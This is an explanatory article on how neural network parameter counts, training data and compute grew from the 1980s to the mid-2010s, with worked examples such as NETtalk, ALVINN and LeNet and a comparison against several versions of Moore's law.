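# Growth of neural network size and training data since the 1980s, compared with Moore's law

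## What do parameter counts, data volumes and Moore's law measure?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, such as reading a handwritten digit or predicting the next word of a text. What it does depends on numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Networks of the 1980s had thousands of parameters and learned from thousands of examples, while the largest networks of 2026 have trillions of parameters and learn from trillions of words. This growth is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The comparison requires care because network size can mean more than one thing, training data is measured in several units, and people use the name "Moore's law" for several different trends.

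### Units, connections and parameters

A network consists of simple elements called units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, write this as

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and f the activation function. The function f has to bend the result in some way. If it were a straight line, any stack of units would reduce to one linear formula. Units sit in layers, and those in one layer receive the same inputs but have their own weights and biases.

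A parameter is any number inside the network that training adjusts, including both weights and biases. In a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every input, the number of parameters is the number of inputs times the number of units, plus one bias per unit (Raschka, 2024, *Machine Learning Q and AI*). A network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units (the ones between input and output) and 2 output units has 10 × 5 = 50 weights and 5 biases in its hidden layer, and 5 × 2 = 10 weights and 2 biases in its output layer. That makes 67 parameters for 7 units and 60 connections. Doubling every layer, to 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 4 outputs, doubles the units to 14 but raises the parameters to 254, because the number of connections between two layers grows with the product of their widths. A large network therefore has far more parameters than units, and either count is a poor guide to the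 other.

Training begins with random parameters. The computer feeds in an example, works out the network's answer layer by layer (the forward pass) and measures the error E. It then works backward from the output to find, for every parameter, how much E would change if that parameter rose slightly. This backward pass is back-propagation, and the resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

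new w = old w − η × (slope of E with respect to w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the computer usually averages the slopes over a small batch of examples before each step, and it repeats the procedure thousands or millions of times.

In the 67-parameter network, each connection has its own weight. In networks for images, connections often share weights. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that read digits from US zip codes. Many of its units shared one set of weights, because a feature detector useful in one part of the image would probably be useful elsewhere too. The first layer held four "feature maps" of 576 units each. Each unit looked at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which takes 25 weights and a bias, and all 576 units in a map used the same 26 numbers. One map had 576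 × 26 = 14,976 connections but 26 parameters. The whole network had 4,635 units (including the input pixels), 98,442 connections and 2,578 parameters, or about 38 connections per parameter.

Le Cun and colleagues wanted a low parameter count. They wrote that a fully connected network strong enough for the task would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly", meaning that it would fit its training images but fail on new ones. They cut the number of free parameters to a quarter of that in an earlier version of their network. A small parameter count from this period can therefore reflect a design choice as well as a shortage of computing power.

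### Examples, hours and tokens

The size of a training set is the number of distinct examples in it. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts each example once, however often it is used in training. The zip-code network learned from 9,840 images, 7,291 of them handwritten and 2,549 printed, and trained for 30 epochs, or complete passes through the set. It processed 295,200 images in all, which determined how much arithmetic the training took, but its data set size is 9,840, the number of distinct images it had to learn from.

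What counts as one example depends on the task. For an image classifier it is a picture, and for a game-playing system it is a single time step. For a language model it is a token, which is a word or piece of a word that software has split from the text before the model receives it. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a guide to the database kept by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or that 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. At that ratio, the 499 billion tokens in the data set for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, are about 374 billion words. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean the guide assumes one word per token, and it labels all these ratios "mainly guesstimates". Older Epoch figures count text in words and newer ones count it in tokens, so the same English data set looks about a third larger in the newer figures.

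Speech researchers report training data in hours, which the guide converts to words using a reading speed of 228 English words a minute, or 13,680 an hour. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer that the Chinese company Baidu presented in 2015, learned English from 11,940 hours of recordings, or about 163 million words at that rate. At 150 words a minute, a speaking rate the guide also mentions, the total would be about 107 million. The guide's worked example is much further off because it multiplies the hours by 820,800, sixty times the correct factor. The result is 9.8 billion words, more than the 8 billion the guide gives for GPT-2, a text model from 2019, and plotting it would show a false jump in speech data.

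Even with correct conversions, a spoken word, a written word and a labeled photograph carry different amounts of information. Our World in Data therefore limits direct comparisons to systems within one domain. Growth rates within a domain are more reliable than any single curve fitted across all domains.

### Training compute

Parameters and data meet in a third quantity, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every input, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* gives the formula

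training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes over the data

The factor of 2 represents the one multiplication and one addition that each connection needs. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. For the zip-code network, this gives 6 × 98,442 × 9,840 × 30, or about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Using parameters instead of connections would make the result 38 times too small.

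In most language models each parameter is used about once per token, so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens × passes. This shortcut gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the example of the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, based on 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion processed tokens. Most of the gap comes from the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which hold 62 million parameters but need only a lookup. The shortcut is off by much more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parameter blocks. For those models, Epoch counts only the blocks in use.

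When a developer publishes too little for such a count, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of that peak they reached, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one of its Image GPT models, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30 percent utilization, that is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

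Most long-run comparisons rest on these estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on Epoch's records of more than 3,700 models since the 1950s. A model qualifies as notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to train. Epoch expects the figures it grades "confident" to lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within about 31, each with 90 percent probability. It grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as speculative. A threefold error hardly shows on a curve that climbs through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it can easily reverse the ranking of two models from the same year.

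### Moore's law in its several versions

Gordon Moore published the first version of Moore's law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), while he was directing research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so the cost per component falls at first and then rises. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled each year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

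The same article also forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make. A tenfold fall in five years is a halving about every 18 months, so the trends in cost and component count moved at different rates from the start.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke this growth down by source. On the yearly-doubling curve, the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit and device designs that wasted less of the surface. He thought better designs could add at most another factor of four. Without that source of growth, he wrote, the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. Most people now mean this version when they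 refer to Moore's law.

According to *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), the slowdown came sooner than that because a memory technology that Moore had counted on failed in practice. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. He also noticed that Moore's 1975 graph had no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that no product in those years had come close to the attainable limit. Since his curve showed that limit, the fair comparison is with the largest networks of each period, not the average ones.

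Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the popular 18-month version to David House, an executive at Intel, which Moore had co-founded, and dates it to around 1975. Moore himself said "I never said 18 months" in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. The 18-month version also often refers to the performance of a chip instead of its number of transistors. The two don't always rise together. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989 and 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds stopped rising while transistor counts kept growing.

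An even looser version of Moore's law concerns price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Coding Horror's *Moore's Law in Practical Terms* prefers this version, after finding that transistor counts on Intel's processors had doubled every 24 months, not every 18. Price-performance is often the more useful comparison for neural networks, since a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only if computing gets cheaper. Writers on AI sometimes mix the versions. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes training compute before 2010 as growing in line with Moore's law, "doubling roughly every 20 months", but later defines the law as a doubling of transistor density every two years. It adds that people often simplify this to a doubling of performance.

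### Converting between growth rates

Some authors report growth as a doubling time, the period in which a steadily growing quantity doubles, and others as orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Since doubling a number adds log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 to its logarithm, the conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / (OOMs per year)

Moore's 1965 forecast can be used to check the conversion from orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year to doubling time. He predicted growth from 50 components to 65,000 in ten years, which is a factor of 1,300, or 3.11 OOMs. At 0.311 OOMs per year, the doubling time is 11.6 months, close to the one year he stated.

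| Doubling time | OOMs per year | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.60 | 4-fold | about 1,050,000-fold |
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 0.30 | 2-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months (popular version) | 0.20 | 1.59-fold | 102-fold |
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 0.15 | 1.41-fold | 32-fold |
| 39 months | 0.09 | 1.24-fold | 8.4-fold |

Rounding a growth rate can substantially change the doubling time calculated from it. Sevilla and colleagues list the growth of training compute up to 2010 as both 0.2 OOMs per year and a doubling every 21.3 months, but the rounded 0.2 converts to a doubling every 18 months. The choice of which version of Moore's law to compare against matters at least as much. Over forty years, a doubling every 24 months multiplies a quantity by about a million, and a doubling every 18 months by about a hundred million. A trend that doubles every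 21.3 months is faster than the 24-month version, which Moore adopted in 1975, but much slower than the 18-month version, which he said he never stated.

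## How large were neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s?

The examples that made back-propagation popular were tiny. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented the method in *Nature* in 1986 and tried it on two problems. In the first, a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output was trained to detect whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical about its middle. It had 14 weights and 3 biases, or 17 parameters, and learned from all 64 possible rows in 1,425 passes. The second network answered questions about two invented family trees, such as who a given person's aunt is. It had 90 units and about 630 parameters, and it learned 100 facts in 1,500 passes. Both examples were meant to show that hidden units could find useful features without a programmer's help, which required only a few units.

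### NETtalk

A year later back-propagation had a practical task. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn English spelling into speech sounds. It looked at seven letters at a time and worked out the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 inputs. These fed 80 hidden units, and the hidden units fed 26 outputs that stood for features of the sound, such as voicing, vowel height and stress. The number of connections is therefore

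203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 16,240 + 2,080 = 18,320

Sejnowski and Rosenberg give a total of 18,629 parameters, 309 more than the 18,320 connection weights. The difference is one threshold (also called a bias) for each of the network's 203 + 80 + 26 = 309 units. The thresholds on the 203 input units have no effect, because the input text fixes those units' values. Without them, the count is 18,426. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) left them out in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* and counted 13,826 parameters for a NETtalk with 60 hidden units. This choice alone can make published counts of the same design differ by about 1 percent.

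The first training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. After 50 passes, NETtalk chose 95 percent of the sounds correctly, and it got 78 percent right on the next 439 words from the same child, which were new to it. On a VAX 11/780, a common minicomputer of the time, a network of 10,000 weights could learn from about two letters a second, and the full NETtalk would have learned from roughly one. At five characters a word, 50 passes come to about 256,000 letters, which would take nearly three days at that rate. This fits the "few days" that Sejnowski and Rosenberg report.

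### Road images and zip codes

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built networks of very different sizes to steer a van along a road. The 1988 version had 1,125 inputs, 84 hidden units and 126 outputs, for a total of 105,084 connections. It trained on about 50,000 computer-drawn road images. Forty training passes took 3.5 hours on Warp, a ten-processor computer that cost about $350,000.

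Pomerleau's driving network, described in *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was smaller. It had 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a range-finder image of 8 by 32, and one unit indicating whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. With 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, it had 36,627 connections, or 36,702 parameters including biases. It learned from 1,200 simulated images in about half an hour on the Warp computer, then steered a van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through woods.

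Pomerleau later cut the network to 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, or 4,950 connections. This version was trained while a person drove. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that software shifted each camera picture sideways to make 15 views, so that the training data also showed how the road looks when the van is off center. In each cycle, the new views replaced old ones in a store of 200, and the network made one training pass over the store. Training took about 50 cycles, or five minutes on a Sun-4 workstation. At the same processing rate, the version with 36,627 connections would have needed 37 minutes. The small network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Waibel, in his lecture *ALVINN*, counts 3,994 parameters for a version with four hidden units.

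The number of connections in ALVINN fell by about 95 percent between 1988 and the early 1990s, while its driving improved. Pomerleau attributes the fast learning to how the outputs represented a steering direction and to the choice of training examples. For this narrow task, real images of the road helped more than extra parameters.

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, described a larger zip-code network than the 2,578-parameter one from the same year. It had 1,256 units, 64,660 connections and 9,760 parameters, and was trained with 23 passes over 7,291 handwritten digits. Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, rebuilt it and found that training took about 90 seconds on a modern laptop, compared with three days on the original Sun-4/260 workstation. The original run processed about 42,000 connections a second, including the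 backward pass.

### Backgammon, speech and bank checks

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro at IBM developed from 1992 on, needed no labeled examples because it learned by playing backgammon against itself. An early version had 198 inputs that described the board, 40 hidden units and 4 outputs that estimated the chances of each result, for a total of about 8,100 parameters. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the previous position toward its estimate of the new one. It played hundreds of thousands of games in training. At about fifty moves each, these games contained on the order of ten million positions, far more than the number of examples collected for NETtalk or ALVINN.

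Speech also offered plenty of data, and the speech networks of the early 1990s were much larger. Nelson Morgan of the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley and Hervé Bourlard, then at Philips in Brussels, combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, the standard statistical method in speech recognition. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each a speech sound or part of one, and searches for the sequence that best accounts for the recording. For this it needs the probability of each short slice of sound, given each state. In the design that Bourlard and Morgan, in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, describe, the network looks at a slice together with its neighbors and estimates the reverse, the probability of each state given the sound. Bayes' rule connects the two:

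P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

Dividing the network's output for a state by how common that state is gives the likelihood used in the Markov model, up to a factor that is the same for every state. *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) developed this statistical interpretation further. The networks usually had one wide hidden layer and reached hundreds of thousands of parameters. There was enough data to train networks of that size because recognizers usually cut speech into slices 10 milliseconds apart, so one hour of recording supplied 360,000 training examples.

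*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) presented LeNet-5 as the core of a commercial system that was reading millions of bank checks a month. The network had 340,908 connections but only about 60,000 parameters, because many connections shared weights. It learned from 60,000 images of digits. Training took two to three days on one 200-megahertz processor of a Silicon Graphics server, about as long as the 1989 zip-code reader had needed on a Sun workstation.

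| Network | Task | Units, with inputs | Parameters | Training examples | Machine and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry network (1986) | spotting symmetrical rows | 9 | 17 | 64 rows | 1,425 passes |
| Family trees (1986) | completing family relations | 90 | about 630 | 100 facts | 1,500 passes |
| NETtalk (1987) | pronouncing English | 309 | 18,629 | 1,024 words | VAX-class minicomputer, a few days |
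| ALVINN (1989) | steering a van | 1,292 | 36,702 | 1,200 images | Warp, half an hour |
| Zip-code reader (1989) | reading digits | 1,256 | 9,760 | 7,291 images | Sun-4/260, three days |
| Later ALVINN (early 1990s) | steering a van | 995 | 4,985 | a changing store of 200 images | Sun-4, five minutes |
| TD-Gammon (from 1992) | playing backgammon | 242 | about 8,100 | hundreds of thousands of games | self-play |
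| Hybrid speech recognizers (early 1990s) | recognizing speech | about 1,000 or more | hundreds of thousands | 360,000 slices per hour of speech | Ring Array Processor |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | reading digits | about 9,100 | about 60,000 | 60,000 images | one 200 MHz processor, two to three days |

The size of the networks in this table depended more on the task, the available data and the laboratory's computer than on the year, so it does not rise steadily over time.

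### What ordinary computers could store and process

Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that "we were limited by our computational resources to exploring small networks". The *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) shows how tight that limit was. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, commissioned the study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which ran it from October 1987 to February 1988. The study rates the computers then in use by how many connections they could hold in memory and how many they could process per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time a machine needed to go once through the largest network it could hold.

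| Machine | Connections stored | Connections per second | Time for one run through all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4 seconds |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1 second |
| VAX minicomputer | 32 million | 100,000 | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| Warp, ten processors | 320,000 | 10 million | 0.03 seconds |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million | 0.04 seconds |
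| MX-1/16 (projected) | 50 million | 120 million | 0.4 seconds |

A VAX's speed limited network size long before its memory did. A network that filled the VAX's memory would have needed 37 days for one pass through 10,000 examples. Warp and the Cray were fast enough for larger networks than they could hold in memory. Lincoln Laboratory favored the MX-1/16, an experimental machine expected to balance speed and memory better, but in 1988 its designers had only partly proved it.

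Lincoln Laboratory found one network with 400,000 units and 17 million connections, which ran slowly on a VAX and filled in the outline of a tank partly hidden behind trees. Its wiring came from a theory of human vision rather than from training, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of learned parameters. But it shows that researchers in 1988 could simulate a very large network if they didn't have to train it.

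The laboratory concluded that hardware was holding the field back. It estimated that the simulators of the day processed about 10 million connections a second, compared with a billion for a fly's nervous system, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Its survey of applications only partly supports this conclusion. Researchers described 77 applications to the panel, all with requirements well within the capacity of existing simulators. Only four were in use, all on personal computers.

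Lincoln Laboratory's explanation was that, without funding, people had built their applications on cheap computers and fitted the networks to them. That is plausible, and it means that the fastest machine of 1988 is a poor guide to what most people could train. According to Popular Science's *From the archives*, the study recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years.

### Computers built for neural networks

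Researchers who could not wait for faster workstations used parallel computers. Pomerleau and colleagues used Warp, a general-purpose parallel machine with ten processors, and needed two attempts to use it well. Their first program gave each processor a tenth of the units in every layer, along with their weights. The network therefore had to fit into the processors' small local memories, and fetching weights from those memories slowed the calculation.

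In March 1988 Pomerleau and colleagues began dividing the examples instead. Nine processors each ran the whole network on a different ten examples, while the weights streamed in from a larger shared memory. The tenth processor added up the others' changes and updated the weights. This is data parallelism, in which copies of one model work on different examples and combine their results. Each processor now used an arriving weight for ten examples, and a network no longer had to fit into local memory. The weights changed only once every 90 examples, but Pomerleau and colleagues considered this acceptable because a single update is usually small compared with the weight itself.

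The new program ran NETtalk at 17 million connections a second, compared with 0.05 million on the Ridge 32, the minicomputer Sejnowski and Rosenberg had first used. By the end of 1989, Witbrock and Zagha had reached 900 million on the same benchmark with the GF11, an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors (*An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, 1989). The GF11 was 18,000 times as fast as the Ridge 32. At a doubling every two years, Moore's law would take 28 years to produce that speedup, but researchers with access to such a parallel machine could get it at once.

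Morgan's group at ICSI built its own computer, the Ring Array Processor, with neural networks in mind. According to *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, by Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, each circuit board carried four commercial signal-processing chips, and a Sun workstation could host up to 16 boards. Each chip stored some rows of the weight matrix and calculated the outputs of the corresponding units. The chips then passed their results around a ring until every chip had the complete set. The number of transfers grew with the number of units, while the arithmetic grew with the number of connections, which was roughly the square of the number of units. Communication therefore took a smaller share of the time in larger networks, so the design suited wide layers.

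Unlike the Warp program, this one updated the weights after every example. Kohn and colleagues argue that this shortens training considerably when a large data set contains many similar examples, as speech does. With ten boards and 40 chips, they measured 574 million connections a second when the network only produced answers and 106 million weight updates a second when it learned. At 106 million updates a second, a network of 300,000 parameters could learn from a million slices of speech in about 47 minutes, compared with more than two months on the Ridge 32.

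Kohn and colleagues report training studies that would have taken over a century on a SPARCstation 2, a workstation of the early 1990s. They rate the workstation at 2 million operations a second and the ten-board machine at a billion, so a century of computing on the workstation would take the ten-board machine about ten weeks. The group was already designing two successors, SPERT, a single board meant to match all ten, and the CNS-1, with a target of 200 billion operations a second. *Extensible linear floating point SIMD neurocomputer array processor*, by Means and Lisenbee, describes a neural computer with 16 to 64 processors, also joined in a ring.

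Even so, progress fell well short of what Lincoln Laboratory's panel had predicted in early 1988, which was hardware that could hold 10 billion connections and process a trillion per second within five or six years. The Ring Array Processor, one of the faster machines built for neural networks, was more than a thousand times slower than the panel had predicted.

### Scarce examples and the fear of overfitting

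Training examples were scarce, so more computing power would not have solved every problem. One network in the DARPA study learned to tell an undersea rock from a metal cylinder by their sonar echoes, using 104 echoes for training and another 104 for testing. A vowel classifier had about 330 spoken vowels, half of them for training. Its developer compensated by reusing the training recordings over 50,000 trials.

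Pomerleau at first avoided real road images because collecting enough of them, in all light and weather, was too much work. But drawing 1,200 artificial images took about six hours on a Sun-4, eight times as long as the 45 minutes that training then took on Warp, and a network trained on gentle artificial curves had trouble with a sharp real one. For networks that read checks, the difficulty was labeling. To train a network to reject badly separated characters, someone had to go through the fragments by hand and decide, for example, whether the right half of a 4 should count as a 1.

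With so few examples, a large network seemed dangerous. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues summarized the theory in one formula:

test error − training error ≈ k (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the network's capacity (the range of patterns it can fit, which tends to grow with its number of parameters), k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If capacity quadruples while the data stay the same, the gap between training error and error on new cases grows by a factor of two to four. A larger network also has a lower training error, so each data set has a best network size, beyond which extra parameters increase the error on new cases. Researchers at the time often turned this into rules of thumb for how many examples each parameter needs.

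NETtalk shows why a small network could be an advantage. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random noise to the weights and found that about 4 bits of precision per weight were enough. The network therefore held roughly 80,000 bits of information, while the 20,012-word dictionary they used for testing took up nearly 2 million bits. NETtalk could not have memorized the dictionary, so it had to learn regularities of English spelling to do well on it.

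### The contemporary case for larger networks

The same experiments showed that more parameters could improve accuracy. On the 1,000 most common English words, a version of NETtalk without hidden units reached at most 82 percent accuracy, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98 percent. That larger network then scored 77 percent on the full dictionary without further training and 90 percent after five passes through it. Widening the window from 7 letters to 11 raised accuracy on the common words from 95 to 97.5 percent. A second hidden layer of 80 units helped with unfamiliar words, although few researchers built much deeper networks, partly because the error signal tended to fade as it passed back through many layers. NETtalk's makers ran out of computing time before their results gave any sign that it had reached its best size.

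Morgan argued for size most openly. The subtitle of his 1994 paper, *Big Dumb Neural Nets*, calls its method a working brute force approach to speech recognition. The networks were "dumb" in that they had one hidden layer, full connections between layers and little built-in knowledge of speech. Their strength came from hundreds of thousands of parameters, large amounts of recorded speech and a computer fast enough to train them on it. The designers of the zip-code readers did nearly the opposite, using their knowledge of images to remove parameters. The difference in data explains much of why both approaches worked. A few hours of speech gave Morgan's group over a million examples, compared with 7,291 digits for the zip-code reader.

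There was also a tentative theoretical argument for larger networks. Many researchers had expected gradient descent to get stuck in local minima, settings of the parameters that are far from the best but that no small step can improve. In practice, this rarely caused serious trouble. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues called its rarity "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" and reported a conjecture that networks are usually larger than their task requires and that the extra dimensions offer ways around the bad regions. If so, surplus parameters made a network easier to train, even where they made overfitting more likely.

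This earlier work did not settle how large a network should be for a given amount of data. At the end of the 1990s, Ellis and Morgan studied that question in *Size matters* by varying network size and training set size in the same experiment.

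## Did parameter counts keep pace with Moore's law up to the mid-2010s?

Networks built within a few years of each other varied so much in size that a growth rate has to be estimated from many models, and the published estimates disagree. In the textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) found that networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years, a little slower than Moore's law. In Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón (2021) plotted 139 systems and estimated by eye a doubling every 18 to 24 months, which would match or beat Moore's law. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to 109 models and got a doubling time of 39.1 months.

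| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per network | from the first hidden units to the mid-2010s | 28.8 months | 18-fold |
| Parameters per model, by eye | 2000 to 2016–18 | 18 to 24 months | 32- to 102-fold |
| Parameters per model, fitted line | 1952 to 2018 | 39.1 months | 8.4-fold |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975) | | 24 months | 32-fold |

The estimates disagree mostly because researchers counted different things and started from different years. Together, the estimates suggest that model sizes fell well behind Moore's law between the 1950s and 2000, then roughly kept pace with it until the mid-2010s.

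### Counting units

The 2.4-year figure refers to units, not parameters, because Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wanted to compare networks with brains. Their graph shows 20 networks, from the perceptron of 1958, which had no hidden units, to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. For comparison, it also shows animals from the sponge to the human. Extending the trend, they expected no network to have as many neurons as a human brain until at least the 2050s.

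We can check that date using AlexNet, the image classifier presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It had about 650,000 units. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, about 150,000 times as many. Networks would need about 17 doublings to match that number, which would take until 2053 at 2.4 years per doubling.

How fast parameters grew over the same period depends on how the networks grew. If fully connected layers only became wider, parameters grew with the square of the number of units and doubled every 14.4 months, well ahead of Moore's law. If each unit kept the same number of incoming connections, parameters doubled only every 28.8 months, as the units did. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the number of connections per unit had been within a factor of ten of the number in mammalian brains for decades.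 This suggests the slower rate, although shared weights make it harder to infer parameter counts from connections.

NETtalk had about 60 parameters per unit, LeNet-5 about 7 and AlexNet about 92. Between LeNet-5 in 1998 and AlexNet in 2012, the number of units grew about 71-fold, doubling every 27 months, while the number of parameters grew 1,000-fold, doubling every 17 months. Growth between these two networks was slower than Moore's law in units but faster in parameters. AlexNet's unit count is also uncertain. Krizhevsky and colleagues give 650,000 neurons in the text of their paper, but the abstract on the conference's website gives 500,000, which would make the doubling time for units 29 months.

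### How Epoch AI built its data set

Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón collected their parameter counts by reading hundreds of technical papers. When a paper gave no count, they could often calculate one from its description of the network. They included systems they judged notable, looking for more than 1,000 citations, a paper-of-the-year award or a place in later histories of the field. They expected to have made mistakes and offered readers $5 for each error or missing system reported.

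By 2022 the data set had grown to 238 models. A model could now also qualify by setting a record on a relevant benchmark or by being used in an important product, such as a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues took only the largest model from each paper.

The 2021 article lists several biases in its sample of systems. Epoch AI included more academic than commercial systems, because companies publish less, and concentrated on papers in English about vision, language and games, with comparatively few on speech or self-driving. The researchers tended to include papers that made the parameter count easy to find, especially those about models built to test how large a model could be. They also say they favored systems they found interesting or impressive.

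Several of these biases probably make growth look faster than it was. Early systems usually count as notable because they introduced an idea, which a toy network could do. The symmetry network of 1986, for example, had 17 parameters. Recent systems often count as notable because they set records, and record-setting systems tend to be large. If so, the average network in use grew more slowly than the average notable one.

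Early systems are also scarce. Only 25 of the 139 systems in the 2021 data set date from before 2000. In the 2022 version, 80 percent of the models come from after 2010, which leaves about 48 for the six decades before. Villalobos and colleagues warn that the data are reliable only for the last decade. The few old models still strongly affect the fitted line, because a point's effect on the slope increases with its distance from the average date. If that average were 2000, a model from 1955 would have three times the effect of one from 2015.

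Some of these old systems weren't neural networks. The 2021 data set includes Bayesian networks, support vector machines (a method that separates classes of examples with the widest possible margin) and other statistical models. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) plots a version of Epoch's data whose first entry is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. Theseus found its way through a maze and stored the route in relays. The data set lists it with 40 parameters, one for each wall. That count has little to do with how large a neural network people could train.

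### What moves the result

Different starting dates explain most of the gap between the estimated doubling times of 18 to 24 months and 39.1 months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that models grew from about 10 parameters in 1952 to 30 million in 2018, which is 21.5 doublings. If sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 on, 9 to 12 of those doublings happened in the last 18 years, leaving 9.5 to 12.5 for the 48 years before 2000, or one every four to five years. Both estimates can therefore be about right, with slow growth in the twentieth century and growth close to Moore's law afterward.

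Starting the comparison in 1952 is also awkward for Moore's law, since Moore started his count of components per chip in 1959. Choosing a later start has a large effect too. Our World in Data found that parameter counts had doubled about once a year since 2010, but that period runs to late 2024 and includes the much faster growth of language models after 2016–18.

The fitted line has an R² of 0.62, so the date accounts for 62 percent of the variation in the logarithm of model size, and differences between models of the same period account for the rest. Villalobos and colleagues give a doubling time of 36.4 to 40.7 months. This range excludes a two-year doubling over the whole period, provided that the models were selected fairly, which a statistical range cannot guarantee.

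Differences between fields account for some of the scatter. Language models were larger than others long before neural networks dominated the field, because many of them stored separate numbers for each word or phrase. Epoch AI cites Hiero, a statistical translation system from 2005, as an example. Game-playing models were the smallest, and vision models lay in between. Villalobos and colleagues report that models in every category grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude per year before 2018. A rate that rounds to 0.1 can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, which corresponds to doubling times from six years down to two. One field could therefore have kept up with Moore's law while another fell far behind.

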